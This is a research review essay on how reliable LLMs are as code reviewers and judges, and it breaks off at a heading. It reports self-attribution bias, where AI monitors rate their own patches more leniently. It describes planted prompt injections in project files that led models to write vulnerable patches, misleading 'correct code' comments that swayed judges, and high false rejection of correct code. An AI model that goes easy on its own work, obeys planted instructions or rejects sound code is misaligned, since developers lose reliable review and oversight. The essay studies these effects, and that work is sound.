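When a reviewer judges a single program, nothing offsets a misleading comment. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such surface features affect a judge's verdict. They took 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong human solution per problem, and removed all comments. They then made one of six changes that don't affect the program's behaviour and asked six judges whether the code was correct. The table shows how often GPT-4o approved the Python programs.

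| Change to the code | Correct programs approved | Wrong programs approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
| One added function that the program never uses | 77.7% | 32.8% |

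Most of these changes made GPT-4o either more lenient or stricter with both correct and wrong programs. The gap between the two columns, a rough measure of how well it tells correct programs from wrong ones, stays between 43 and 51 percentage points throughout. A comment reading "correct code" raised the false acceptance rate by 12 points, but GPT-4o could still tell the two kinds of program apart.

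Other judges were easier to sway. The same comment raised Llama 3.1 70B's approval rate from 49% to 83% for correct Python programs and from 17% to 42% for wrong ones. Adding more unused functions made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. With eight, it approved 53% of wrong programs, up from 37%. Random two-letter variable names also made it more lenient, although people generally find such names harder to read.

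Moon and colleagues tried to make Gemini 2.0 Flash more robust to surface changes by asking it to write test cases before giving a verdict. The changes then shifted its verdicts on wrong programs by an average of 4.1 points instead of 8.4, and on correct programs by 4.2 instead of 5.2. But its accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

Coding agents routinely comment their own code, and a remark that a function handles all edge cases resembles the "correct code" comment. Moon and colleagues didn't test comments that a generator wrote while writing the code, so we can only guess how much such remarks sway a reviewer.

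### Rejecting correct code

The opposite error, rejecting correct code, can be more common. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five judges on over 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. The simplest prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. A second also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked the judge to explain any rejection and then fix the code. The judges couldn't run the code. The table gives the false rejection rate on two of the three benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP.

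| Judge | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 74.3% |

Every judge rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs, and more when it also had to give an explanation and a fix. On HumanEval, GPT-4o with the fullest prompt caught all four buggy programs it had previously accepted, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones.

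Not all of these differences are reliable. A separate baseline in the same paper, also with the fullest prompt, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 46.0% on HumanEval instead of 36.0%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 25.0% instead of 34.1%. Noise of this size could not explain the increase for GPT-4o, but it might explain the increase for Gemini. Asking for an explanation without a fix had mixed effects, and lowered the false rejection rate for Mistral Small.

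The share of a reviewer's rejections that are mistaken depends on how common wrong code is. If 20 of every 100 programs are wrong, a reviewer with GPT-4o's HumanEval rates for the simplest prompt would reject 19 or 20 of the wrong programs and 21 of the 80 correct ones, so about half of its rejections would be mistaken. With the fullest prompt, three quarters of its rejections would be mistaken.

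#### Why the judges objected

Jin and Chen sorted judges' reasons for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half were claims of a flaw in the program's logic, often without an input that would fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13% were claims of an error at a boundary, and 12% were misreadings of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

A reviewer may correctly reject a program but misdiagnose the bug, which could send the developer to the wrong line. A score based only on verdicts still gives that reviewer full credit. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation matched the type of bug in 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and matched the symptom in at least 95%. Symptoms are often easy to describe because most bugs produce a wrong output. GPT-4o also judged whether the explanations matched, so these figures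 depend on a model's judgement.

Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by running the code. If a judge rejected a program and offered a fix, their filter ran both the program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. It overturned the rejection if, for example, both passed and behaved the same way. The average false rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, while false acceptance rose slightly for most judges. The drop probably overstates what a team could achieve, because the filter uses the benchmark's own tests, and a team that had such tests for new code would need a reviewer much less.

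#### One model, two very different reviewers

GPT-4o approved 37% of the wrong Python programs in Moon and colleagues' experiment, but only 2% to 4% of those in HumanEval and MBPP under Jin and Chen's simplest prompt. The two experiments used different prompts and different kinds of errors. Moon and colleagues used real contest submissions, whose writers presumably thought they were right, while the HumanEval bugs were planted in known solutions. Planted errors may be easier to spot. If so, a low false acceptance rate on them is weak evidence of how many of a generator's own mistakes a reviewer would catch.

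### Agreement with developers

A program can also work without being what the developer wanted. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges against the choices developers had made between two model-written suggestions. It used about 500 choices from each of three settings: autocompletion in an editor, edits requested in words, and chat.

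The best judges agreed with the developers on 68% of completions, 67% of chats and 56% of edits. These figures leave out verdicts that changed when the two suggestions swapped places. Counting those verdicts as failures, as the paper's other accuracy measure apparently does, lowers Claude Sonnet 4's figure on completions from 68% to 56%.

People don't always agree either. In a sample of 30 choices per setting, the majority of annotators agreed with the original developer on 83% of completions, 70% of chats and 67% of edits. The samples are small, but they suggest that no reviewer could come close to 100%, because the choice depends partly on the developer's own preferences.

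Mittal and colleagues built a tool called TRACE to find out where the judges differ from developers. Models and human annotators list criteria, such as clarity or error handling, and a model marks which of the two suggestions meets each criterion better. A regression then estimates how much each criterion weighs in the developers' choices and in each judge's. In chat, judges favoured longer explanations than developers did. They gave less weight than developers did to clarity in completions and edits, and more to whether a completion was functionally sound.

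That last difference is a flaw in a judge meant to predict what developers like, but it could well be an advantage in a reviewer meant to find errors. Low agreement in TRACE is therefore not evidence that a model is bad at finding errors, although it suggests that the model's comments on style will often miss what the team cares about.

### Which findings have held up with newer models?

The newest judges in these four studies are GPT-5 in TRACE and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Jin and Chen's experiment, both released in the second half of 2025. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which tests how cues such as a confident but flawed justification affect code judges, uses three judges, including a small model with three billion parameters.

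TRACE confirmed the effect of answer order that Jiang and colleagues measured in mid-2025. Judging by GPT-5's two accuracy figures for edits, about a quarter of its verdicts changed with the order. TRACE also confirmed that special training as a judge gives no consistent advantage. The results on surface changes may not hold for newer judges, because Moon and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and early 2025, before most judges reasoned at length.

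The accuracy scores are probably the most out of date. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20 points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a current model would probably score well above 82% on the same pairs. But current generators also make fewer and subtler mistakes, so it isn't clear that today's reviewers catch a larger share of the errors in today's code.

### When the tests are wrong

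To count a reviewer's mistakes, an experimenter must know which programs are correct, and most studies use tests to determine this. But the tests can be wrong too. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming tasks, found tests that reject correct solutions. This can happen when a test requires the exact wording of an error message that the task never specified.

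Such a test distorts the reviewer's score. Suppose 100 programs are labeled "wrong" but 20 of them are correct. A perfect reviewer would approve those 20, and the experimenter would record a false acceptance rate of 20%. Tests that are too weak have the opposite effect, because they label wrong programs as correct, and justified rejections are then counted as false. Jin and Chen acknowledge that some of their false rejections could be like this, since a reference solution may follow only one of several reasonable readings of the task.

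Label errors distort scores less when the judge compares two programs. If both programs are correct in 10% of the pairs, a perfect judge has to guess on those pairs and scores 95% on average. This matters little for a judge that scores 60%, but as judges improve, label errors account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

Bad labels can also make errors look correlated. When a rule is ambiguous, like the angle condition in Ron and colleagues' experiment, the generator and the reviewer may both choose a reasonable reading that the test doesn't allow. The experimenter then records a wrong program and a false acceptance on the same task.

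### Review of real pull requests

Deployed reviewers have tools that the judges in these experiments lacked. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, which can search the whole codebase and run code. OpenAI found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than when it saw only the changed lines. The reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day.

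#### Changes by Codex and changes by people

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer remains effective on Codex's code, even though the same underlying model wrote and reviewed it.

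The seven-point gap is hard to interpret. The reviewer may raise more false alarms about Codex's code, or people may take less care over code they didn't write. The two groups of pull requests probably also contain different kinds of work.

Trębacz and colleagues collected problems that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, then measured how many of them GPT-5.1-Codex found again. It consistently found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in Codex-written code. When it was given less computation, its recall also fell more steeply on Codex-written code. Shared blind spots could explain these differences, but the coding loop may also have removed the easy errors before the reviewer saw the code.

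The list of problems includes only errors that an earlier model had noticed, so it omits any error that both generations of reviewer overlook. The experiment therefore can't measure how many errors the generator and reviewer share, and true recall on Codex's code could be well below the measured figure.

#### What accepted comments leave out

The share of comments that developers act on is easy to collect, but it is closer to a measure of precision than of recall. For example, two reviewers might check the same code, which contains 100 defects. One posts 20 comments and developers act on 10, while the other posts 160 and developers act on 80. Both have an acceptance rate of 50%, but if each accepted comment fixes a different defect, the first reviewer has missed 90 defects and the second has missed 20.

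If the generator and the reviewer share a mistaken assumption, the reviewer has no reason to comment on the resulting error, so the error isn't counted when measuring how often its comments are right. The reviewer left no comment on 64% of Codex's pull requests. These include both the sound changes and all the changes in which it missed every error.

Acceptance is also only a rough guide to precision. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls several comments that seemed wrong but turned out to be right after an hour of investigation. A busier developer would probably have dismissed them. Developers may also follow a mistaken comment because complying is quicker than arguing.

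A better sign would be how often merged changes later need a bug fix. OpenAI reports fewer such cases but gives no figures, and it doesn't separate the reviewer's contribution from other changes over the same period. Trębacz also warns that people have begun to treat a clean review as proof that code is safe to deploy. If they read the code less carefully, the errors the reviewer misses will do more harm, even if their number stays the same.

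### The case for ending human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that review by agents should replace mandatory human review, despite the remaining doubts. The paper reports no new experiments, but draws on earlier work to argue that agents can meet each goal of code review faster and more cheaply than people. These goals include finding defects, enforcing conventions and spreading knowledge within a team.

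Monperrus also argues that having people review agent-written code makes little sense. Developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and agents produce far more code than those hours can cover. When people face hundreds of plausible lines and passing tests, they tend to approve the code without examining it closely. An earlier study at Microsoft concluded that code reviews mostly don't find deep bugs even when people write the code.

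The comparison with human reviewers is the most persuasive part of the case. A false acceptance rate of 37% is far from perfect, but the students who read Littlewood and colleagues' railway programs missed 44% of the faults planted in one of them. None of the accuracy experiments above had people and models check the same code for errors, so they can't show which is better.

The evidence for the agents is weaker. Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench, where leading agents resolve most of the issues, but writing a patch that passes tests is a different skill from finding the faults in someone else's patch. The two studies he cites to show that models can review about as well as trained people date from 2022 and 2023. He also calls agent reviews deterministic, which is hard to reconcile with verdicts that change with the wording of a prompt or the order of two answers.

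Monperrus notes that if the same model family writes and reviews the code, their errors may be correlated, and the reviewer may miss the kind of vulnerability that the generator tends to produce. He recommends specialised reviewers for security. To reduce missed defects more generally, he proposes requiring several agents, potentially with different models and prompts, to all approve a change.

Requiring unanimous approval means rejecting more correct programs. If three reviewers each rejected 26% of correct programs independently, together they would reject about 60%. Unanimity also protects against missed errors only to the extent that the reviewers miss different ones. Monperrus co-authored the experiment in which 48 programs by coding agents often failed on the same inputs, even when different agents had written them.

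Correlation can also make a less accurate human reviewer the better choice. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, a model reviewer that missed 40% of errors on average let wrong code through on 13.4% of tasks, because it was weakest where the generator was weakest. A person who missed 60% of errors, but equally often on both kinds of task, would let wrong code through on only 12%. It is unknown whether human reviewers of model-written code miss errors this evenly. Monperrus's description of tired reviewers who approve whatever looks right suggests they might not.

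He would keep human review for high-risk changes, novel architecture, regulated code, and cases where an agent reports uncertainty. He also makes an exception for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. That exception may be much larger than it looks, because an agent can't easily tell when it applies. A model that assumes a week is always 168 hours would have no reason to report uncertainty about the Berlin calendar, so nobody would ask a person to check it.

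## Does a fresh session make the same model an independent reviewer?

The least expensive way to get a second look at model-written code is to have the same model review it, either in the same session or in a new one. Staying in the session costs less because the computer can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. A new session removes the conversation but keeps the same weights, so it should make the model a fairly independent reviewer of its own code only if missed errors come mostly from the conversation.

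### The same patch in three places

*Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves* (Khullar et al., 2026) tests whether a model rates code more favourably when the conversation implies that the model wrote it. Models received issues from SWE-bench with the relevant project's code, and wrote a patch for each issue, a set of changes meant to resolve it. The benchmark's tests then established whether the patch worked. The study used only issues that an older model, Llama 70B, had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common.

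Next, the model rated the patch for correctness from 1 to 10. In the baseline, a new conversation opened with a user message that presented the code as a proposed patch. In the "same turn" arrangement, the prompt asked the model to write a patch and rate it in a single reply. In the "previous turn" arrangement, the patch appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

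Models rated a patch higher, and more often failed to flag low correctness, when the patch appeared in their own turn than when a user supplied the identical patch. A correct patch that already gets a 9 has little room to rise, so the extra leniency mostly raises the ratings of incorrect patches.

Khullar and colleagues found the same effect with security. They planted instructions in the project's files to get models to write vulnerable patches, and kept the cases where this worked. The models then rated the risk of their patches and recommended whether to approve them. The models rated the risk much lower when the patch appeared in their own turn of the conversation.

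Telling a model who wrote a patch hardly changed its ratings. In a new conversation, Khullar and colleagues told each model that it had written an insecure patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. A model's average ratings across these conditions typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. OpenAI's review prompt attributes every change to another engineer, but that wording probably helps little if the review already runs in a new session.

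Changing how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the insecure patches had no consistent effect on its bias either. The bias did weaken when the reasoning became long, though, possibly because the conversation then looked less like something the model would have written.

Khullar and colleagues tested short exchanges with models from 2024 and 2025. They didn't test long coding sessions, in which the model has run hundreds of commands and the software may have replaced the early conversation with a summary. The bias could be stronger in long sessions, because the model has more of its own work to be consistent with, or weaker, because the patch is further back in the conversation.

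### What the AUROC figures compare

The table gives the experiment's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) values for Claude Sonnet 4. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A reviewer that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Who wrote the patches | Rated in the same turn | Rated after a previous turn |
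|---|---|---|
| Another model | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Claude Sonnet 4 put about 1% of pairs in the wrong order when the patches came from elsewhere, and 11% or 8% when the patches were its own.

All four values come from setups in which the patch appeared to be Claude Sonnet 4's own work, so they don't compare a fresh session with an old one. The rater is the same throughout, and the rows differ only in who actually wrote the patches. The drop could therefore come from anchoring, which a new session would prevent, or from the model's own blind spots, which would remain.

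The rating shifts are better evidence for the effect of the conversation because the patch and the weights stay the same and only the position of the patch changes. They don't show how much of the drop from 0.99 to 0.89 a new session would undo.

AUROC also doesn't measure leniency that applies equally to all patches. If every rating rose by two points, the patches' order and the AUROC would stay the same, but a team that merges anything rated 7 or higher would start merging wrong patches that used to get a 5. Khullar and colleagues therefore warn against choosing a threshold using a fixed set of other models' code and then applying it to a model that reviews its own code.

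The 0.99 is surprisingly high. On a similar measure, the best judge in *CodeJudgeBench* picked the correct program in 82% of pairs. The wrong patches from other models were probably easy to spot in this experiment, so I would not expect a reviewer to reach 0.99 on everyday code.

### A model's own patches in a new session

If leniency comes from where the patch appears in the conversation, it should disappear when a user supplies the patch in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues found roughly this in their baseline, where models rated their own patches about as strictly as those of other models.

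This is encouraging, but equal average ratings are weak evidence of independence. A commenter on the post pointed out that models also differ in the quality of the patches they write. Let $R(A,B)$ be the average rating that model $A$ gives to patches by model $B$. The commenter's suggestion amounts to comparing

$$\frac{R(A,A) + R(B,B)}{2} \quad\text{with}\quad \frac{R(A,B) + R(B,A)}{2}$$

Each model appears once as rater and once as author in each average, so differences in strictness and quality largely cancel out, and what remains is favouritism. The same commenter noticed that nearly all raters scored patches by GPT-5 slightly lower than those by the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered whether the ratings carry much signal.

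Even a corrected average can hide a large difference in false acceptance. Suppose 20% of all patches are wrong, and a reviewer in a fresh session gives an 8 to the wrong patches it accepts and a 3 to those it rejects. It accepts 60% of its own wrong patches but only 30% of another model's. Its own wrong patches then average 6.0, and the other model's average 4.5. Across all patches, the gap is only 0.3 points, which looks like minimal leniency, although the reviewer accepts its own errors twice as often.

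### Planted errors in fresh and old sessions

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared fresh-session review with same-session review by counting the errors each found. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each artifact then received five planted errors, 150 in total. For example, one altered function for counting business days excluded Sundays but included Saturdays.

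The same model reviewed every artifact three times in each of four conditions. In two conditions, it worked in the old session, reviewing the artifact either once or a second time with its first review still visible. In the other two, it worked in a new session and received either the artifact alone or the artifact with the original request.

Song scored the reviews by $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

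$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$F_1$ is high only if precision and recall are both high. The table gives the averages over all reviews, with $F_1$ for the code artifacts in the last column.

| Review | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ | $F_1$, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Fresh session, artifact and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 34.1% |
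| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 31.9% |

A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session ($p = 0.004$), but not significantly better than a single review there ($p = 0.26$). Asking the same session to look again is therefore a poor use of a second review.

The first version of the paper claimed that a fresh session does make the same model an independent reviewer, based on the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the old one 25.7%. In the second run, the old session scored higher, 28.6% to 25.0%. Song later excluded the old session's third run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so nobody could confirm that a model had written them. With that run included, the difference would still be significant.

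#### How far to trust the records

Both of Song's papers are single-author preprints that have not been peer reviewed. The remaining same-model records contain no raw model output, and Song describes them as unverified rather than clean.

The scoring is also rough. A program matched each finding to a planted error by awarding points for location, shared keywords and error type. Citing the right line earned three points and a match needed only two, so a reviewer could get credit for an irrelevant complaint about that line. Song did not check the matches by hand.

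Many fresh-session reviews were in English, while those in the old session were mostly in Korean, which also complicates the comparison. The program's keywords came from Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have scored the fresh session too low. On the other hand, the model may review better in English.

#### Which errors the reviews found

The overlap between reviews is better evidence about independence than their average scores. On average, two fresh reviews both found 52.2% of the planted errors that at least one of them found. For a fresh review paired with a same-session review, the figure was 59.9%. If seeing the conversation had made the model miss particular errors, the mixed pair should have overlapped less than the two fresh reviews. Song therefore saw no clear sign that removing the conversation changes which errors the model finds, though reviews by other developers'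 models did overlap less with the model's own.

Adding another fresh session also found fewer errors than independence would predict. The three fresh runs matched 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors. The first run combined with either of the others matched at most 64. If the runs had missed errors independently, the combined total would have been 79 with the second run or 74 with the third. The three sessions were plainly not independent reviewers, but this doesn't prove that they shared a belief, because some errors are harder than others for any reviewer.

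### Why planted errors can't settle the question

Khullar and colleagues found that the conversation affects the review, while Song found no reliable difference between a single review inside the conversation and one outside it. These results are compatible because the reviewers in Song's experiment were not judging their own mistakes.

According to Song, the generator model planted the errors in separate sessions, so the count includes no mistakes the model made unintentionally while writing the artifact. Planted errors resemble a case in Khullar and colleagues' experiment, where the bias often vanished when the patch in the model's own turn came from another model.

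The studies may also have differed in where the reviewed text appeared. Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient towards code in their own turn. Song's script for the same-session prompt instead sends the whole artifact again in the user's message. Nobody recorded the prompts that reviewers in Song's old sessions actually received, but if those prompts followed the script, the reviewers judged text from a user in every condition.

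When an experimenter plants the error, seeing the original conversation can even help the reviewer. Suppose the generator wrote the Berlin calendar code correctly, planning to repeat the call at 9:00 local time, and an experimenter then changed the code to add 168 hours. A reviewer with the old conversation could notice that the code no longer matches the plan. When the generator makes the mistake itself, the plan also specifies 168 hours, so the conversation makes the error look correct.

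The objection also applies to a fresh-session reviewer, even though it would see the same faulty code in both cases, because the two cases give different evidence about the model's weights. If the model originally wrote the calendar correctly, it handled clock changes at least on that occasion, and another session of the same model would probably account for them too. If it chose 168 hours unprompted, it is more likely to make the same assumption when it reviews. An experimenter who plants errors in code that was previously right therefore tends to select mistakes that the model can avoid.

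Planted errors therefore can't reveal the covariance in the escape-rate formula, because the generator didn't determine where they were placed. Song's design could show whether a conversation distracts or helps a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer shares the author's assumptions, with or without the conversation.

### Mistakes that agents made themselves

Testing for inherited beliefs requires errors that the generator made naturally. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, collected many such errors by giving coding agents chains of 20 requests on real software projects. Each request started a new conversation but built on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked the result, and the agents never learned the outcome.

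In a separate review task, models judged finished implementations without knowing who had written them. They were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so outdated models don't explain the result. One likely reason for the large contrast with the AUROC of 0.99 is that the agents had usually submitted this code only after it passed their own tests.

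The figure alone doesn't show whether the model accepted wrong code because it shared the author's beliefs or because the errors were hard to spot. To find out, an experimenter would have to compare how often a model accepts its own wrong code with how often it accepts equally difficult wrong code from others, all in fresh sessions. But the result does show that hiding the author and the conversation isn't enough to make a model a good reviewer.

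The chains are a second, less direct test, because an agent working on a later request is a fresh session of the model that made the earlier mistake. Across the agents, only 14% to 33% of failing tests ever passed again, so a new session on its own rarely led a model to question what an earlier session had built. This isn't a failed review, because nobody had asked the agents to look for old mistakes.

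Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, studied defects that the original task doesn't mention. They collected 212 pairs of real pull requests in which the second fixed a defect introduced by the first. In one case, a contributor changed how the testing tool Pytest recognises a virtual environment, a folder with its own copy of Python and its libraries. The new code looked for a standard marker file. It passed review, but environments made with the popular tool conda didn't contain that file, and users reported problems 23 days later.

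Eleven models attempted the original tasks without any hint of the later defects. On average, they completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without leaving the defect. When Patel and colleagues described the defect, the average success rate was 91.2%. The models could evidently fix most of these problems but didn't think of them. Prompting the models to anticipate problems helped some, including Claude Opus 5, but often made them worse at the original task. Popular review skills, which are ready-made instructions for an agent to check its work, did not raise the share of defects avoided.

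### What the reviewer loses with the conversation

Starting a fresh session removes the earlier conversation, including the author's errors and everything useful the author had found out. For example, a reviewer that sees only the code may lack the information that users run Pytest in conda environments. Giving the new session the facts of the project, but not the author's case for the change, can reduce this loss.

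Project facts hold regardless of who wrote the change. They include the library versions in use, the functions that depend on the changed one, the team's conventions and the user's request. The author's justification is the reasoning behind the change and the claims that it works. For example, "The server stores all times in UTC" is a project fact that the reviewer can check, while "Adding 168 hours is therefore safe" is a justification.

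#### Facts about the project

Reviewers often need more than the changed lines. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of review agents, attributes many of the errors they missed to knowledge they couldn't get from the diff. Catching some of these errors required understanding the whole codebase, and catching others required knowing how a library or communication protocol behaves.

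Supplying such context has produced modest gains. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), models reviewed fragments of Go code, and the study measured how often the resulting revision exactly matched the expected one. Adding the neighbouring code and similar past changes raised the rate of exact matches by 3.76 percentage points when the reviewer listed all the issues it found, but by only 1.16 points when it had to name the main one.

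More context can also make a review worse. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests with issues that human reviewers had flagged. With little more than the diff, the models found 15% to 31% of these issues. All eight did better with a 2,000-token prompt containing the diff and a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt that added information about execution, behaviour and tests (tokens are words or parts of words). Kumar suggests that models lose focus in long contexts, but that seems doubtful when the prompts differ by only 500 tokens. The kind of material added may matter more than its length.

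The relevance of the supplied code is one plausible factor. *AACR-Bench* (2026) analyses errors in reviews where a search program had automatically selected code from the rest of the project. Much of that code had nothing to do with the problem, and the models reliably caught only what was visible in the diff, such as spelling mistakes. The analysis supports using agents that look up what they need during the review. Such agents also depend less on evidence supplied by the generator.

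In Song's experiment, fresh reviewers who saw the request scored lower than those who didn't, although the difference fell just short of significance ($p = 0.057$). Planted factual errors and contradictions are often visible in the artifact itself, so the request had little to add. It may help much more in ordinary review. If a user asks for a report on all customers and the program lists only active ones, the code can be consistent, and a reviewer without the request has nothing to compare it with.

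#### The author's case for the change

An explanation can mislead a reviewer even in a new session. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* includes a task based on Selenium, a browser automation tool, in which every model endorsed a faulty condition. A code comment and the pull request description both stated the intended behaviour, and the models accepted these statements although the code did something else. The agents could have run the code to check, but they rarely did so across the benchmark.

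This is a single task, but other experiments suggest the same thing. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that the framing of a pull request's description can make model reviewers miss known vulnerabilities, and that removing the description restores detection. Moon and colleagues' "correct code" comment also increased false acceptance. The slight benefit of explanations in *CodeJudgeBench* is weak evidence to the contrary.

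*R2E-Gym* (2025) comes closest to testing a white-box judge. Its verifiers read the full record of an agent's work and predicted, without running anything, whether the final patch was correct. They relied heavily on the agent's stated thoughts rather than on the patch. In one example, a verifier approved a wrong patch, and its attention scores were highest on the agent's reasoning. Attention scores are a crude guide to why a model reaches a verdict, but the experiment also varied whether the verifier received the patch, which is more direct evidence.

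Besides the generator's justifications, the record shows what it did, including any tests it deleted or commands that failed. A fresh-session reviewer could receive the list of changed files and the test results without the generator's commentary. If the reviewer needs a claim from that commentary, such as "only administrators can call this function", it can verify the claim in the code.

Separating facts from justification is harder when the generator also writes the project's documentation. Suppose it finishes the Berlin calendar and then adds a line to the project notes saying that weekly events repeat every 168 hours. A reviewer in a new session would read this as a project convention and find that the calendar follows it.

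## Does a different model catch the errors that the author's model misses?

Switching to a different model changes the weights, which starting a fresh session with the same model does not. But the new model may also be a better or worse reviewer overall, and many experiments can't separate the effect of reviewing skill from the effect of using different weights.

### What a reviewer adds

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure how much a reviewer (the "verifier") adds to an author (the "solver"). Their *verifier gain* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all the solver's answers that are correct:

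$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f} - a$$

Here $a$ is the solver's accuracy, $t$ is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, and $f$ is the verifier's false acceptance rate. Lu and colleagues call the fraction precision, but it is the precision of the verifier's approvals, not of the defects it reports.

Suppose a generator writes 100 programs, 70 of them correct, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones, which is 63. With a false acceptance rate of 0.5, it also accepts 15 of the 30 wrong programs, so 81% of the 78 accepted programs are correct, a gain of 0.11 over the generator's 70%. With a false acceptance rate of 0.2, it accepts six wrong programs, so 91% of the accepted programs are correct and the gain is 0.21. A reviewer that tosses a coin accepts correct and wrong programs at the same rate, so its gain is zero on average.

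If a team merges whatever the reviewer accepts and gives the rest to a person, the gain is the improvement in the merged code. Lu and colleagues instead consider a solver that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, and argue that its accuracy then approaches the verifier's precision. This is true for a single problem but can fail badly for a mixture of easy and hard ones. Suppose a solver is right 95% of the time on half of the problems and 5% of the time on the other half, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The formula gives a gain of 0.32, but retrying until acceptance raises accuracy only from 50% to 59%, because most of the accepted answers to the hard problems are still wrong.

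The measure still seems useful for ranking pairs of models. Lu and colleagues tested 144 combinations of solver and verifier, letting the solver retry up to ten times, and the predicted gains correlated with the actual improvements.

### Judging answers from the same family

The study covers 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They worked on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, school mathematics, science questions and general knowledge, but none involved coding. The models then judged their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families.

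Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. The gains from judging were smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when it judged answers from another family. Being a better solver didn't help a model improve its own answers.

Lu and colleagues suspect that the strongest models gain little from a further check because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A coding agent that has run its tests several times would probably also gain little from a further check.

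They also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. To measure resemblance, they converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. When the solver and verifier came from different families, the gain fell as the resemblance grew.

Differences in solver accuracy weaken the comparison between families. A strong model judging itself reviews a strong model's answers, while the other families it judges include many weaker models, whose answers leave more room for improvement. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a gain of 0.08 with a solver that is 90% accurate, and 0.32 with one that is 50% accurate. Part of the advantage across families could therefore arise even if no two models shared a blind spot. The higher false acceptance rate may also partly reflect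 subtler errors, since *CodeJudgeBench* found that programs written by stronger models were harder for judges in general.

The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models further trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, so some pairs that count as cross-family have a common ancestor. If shared ancestry makes errors more alike, the study understates the benefit of an unrelated verifier.

Verifiers also helped more on Sudoku, logic and mathematics than on factual questions, even when the verifier and the solver came from different model families. A completed Sudoku is easy to check against the rules, but checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. Code review involves both kinds of checking. A reviewer can find an off-by-one error by tracing a loop, but finding a wrong assumption about a library requires knowledge of the library or a way to look it up.

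### The same wrong answers for every reviewer

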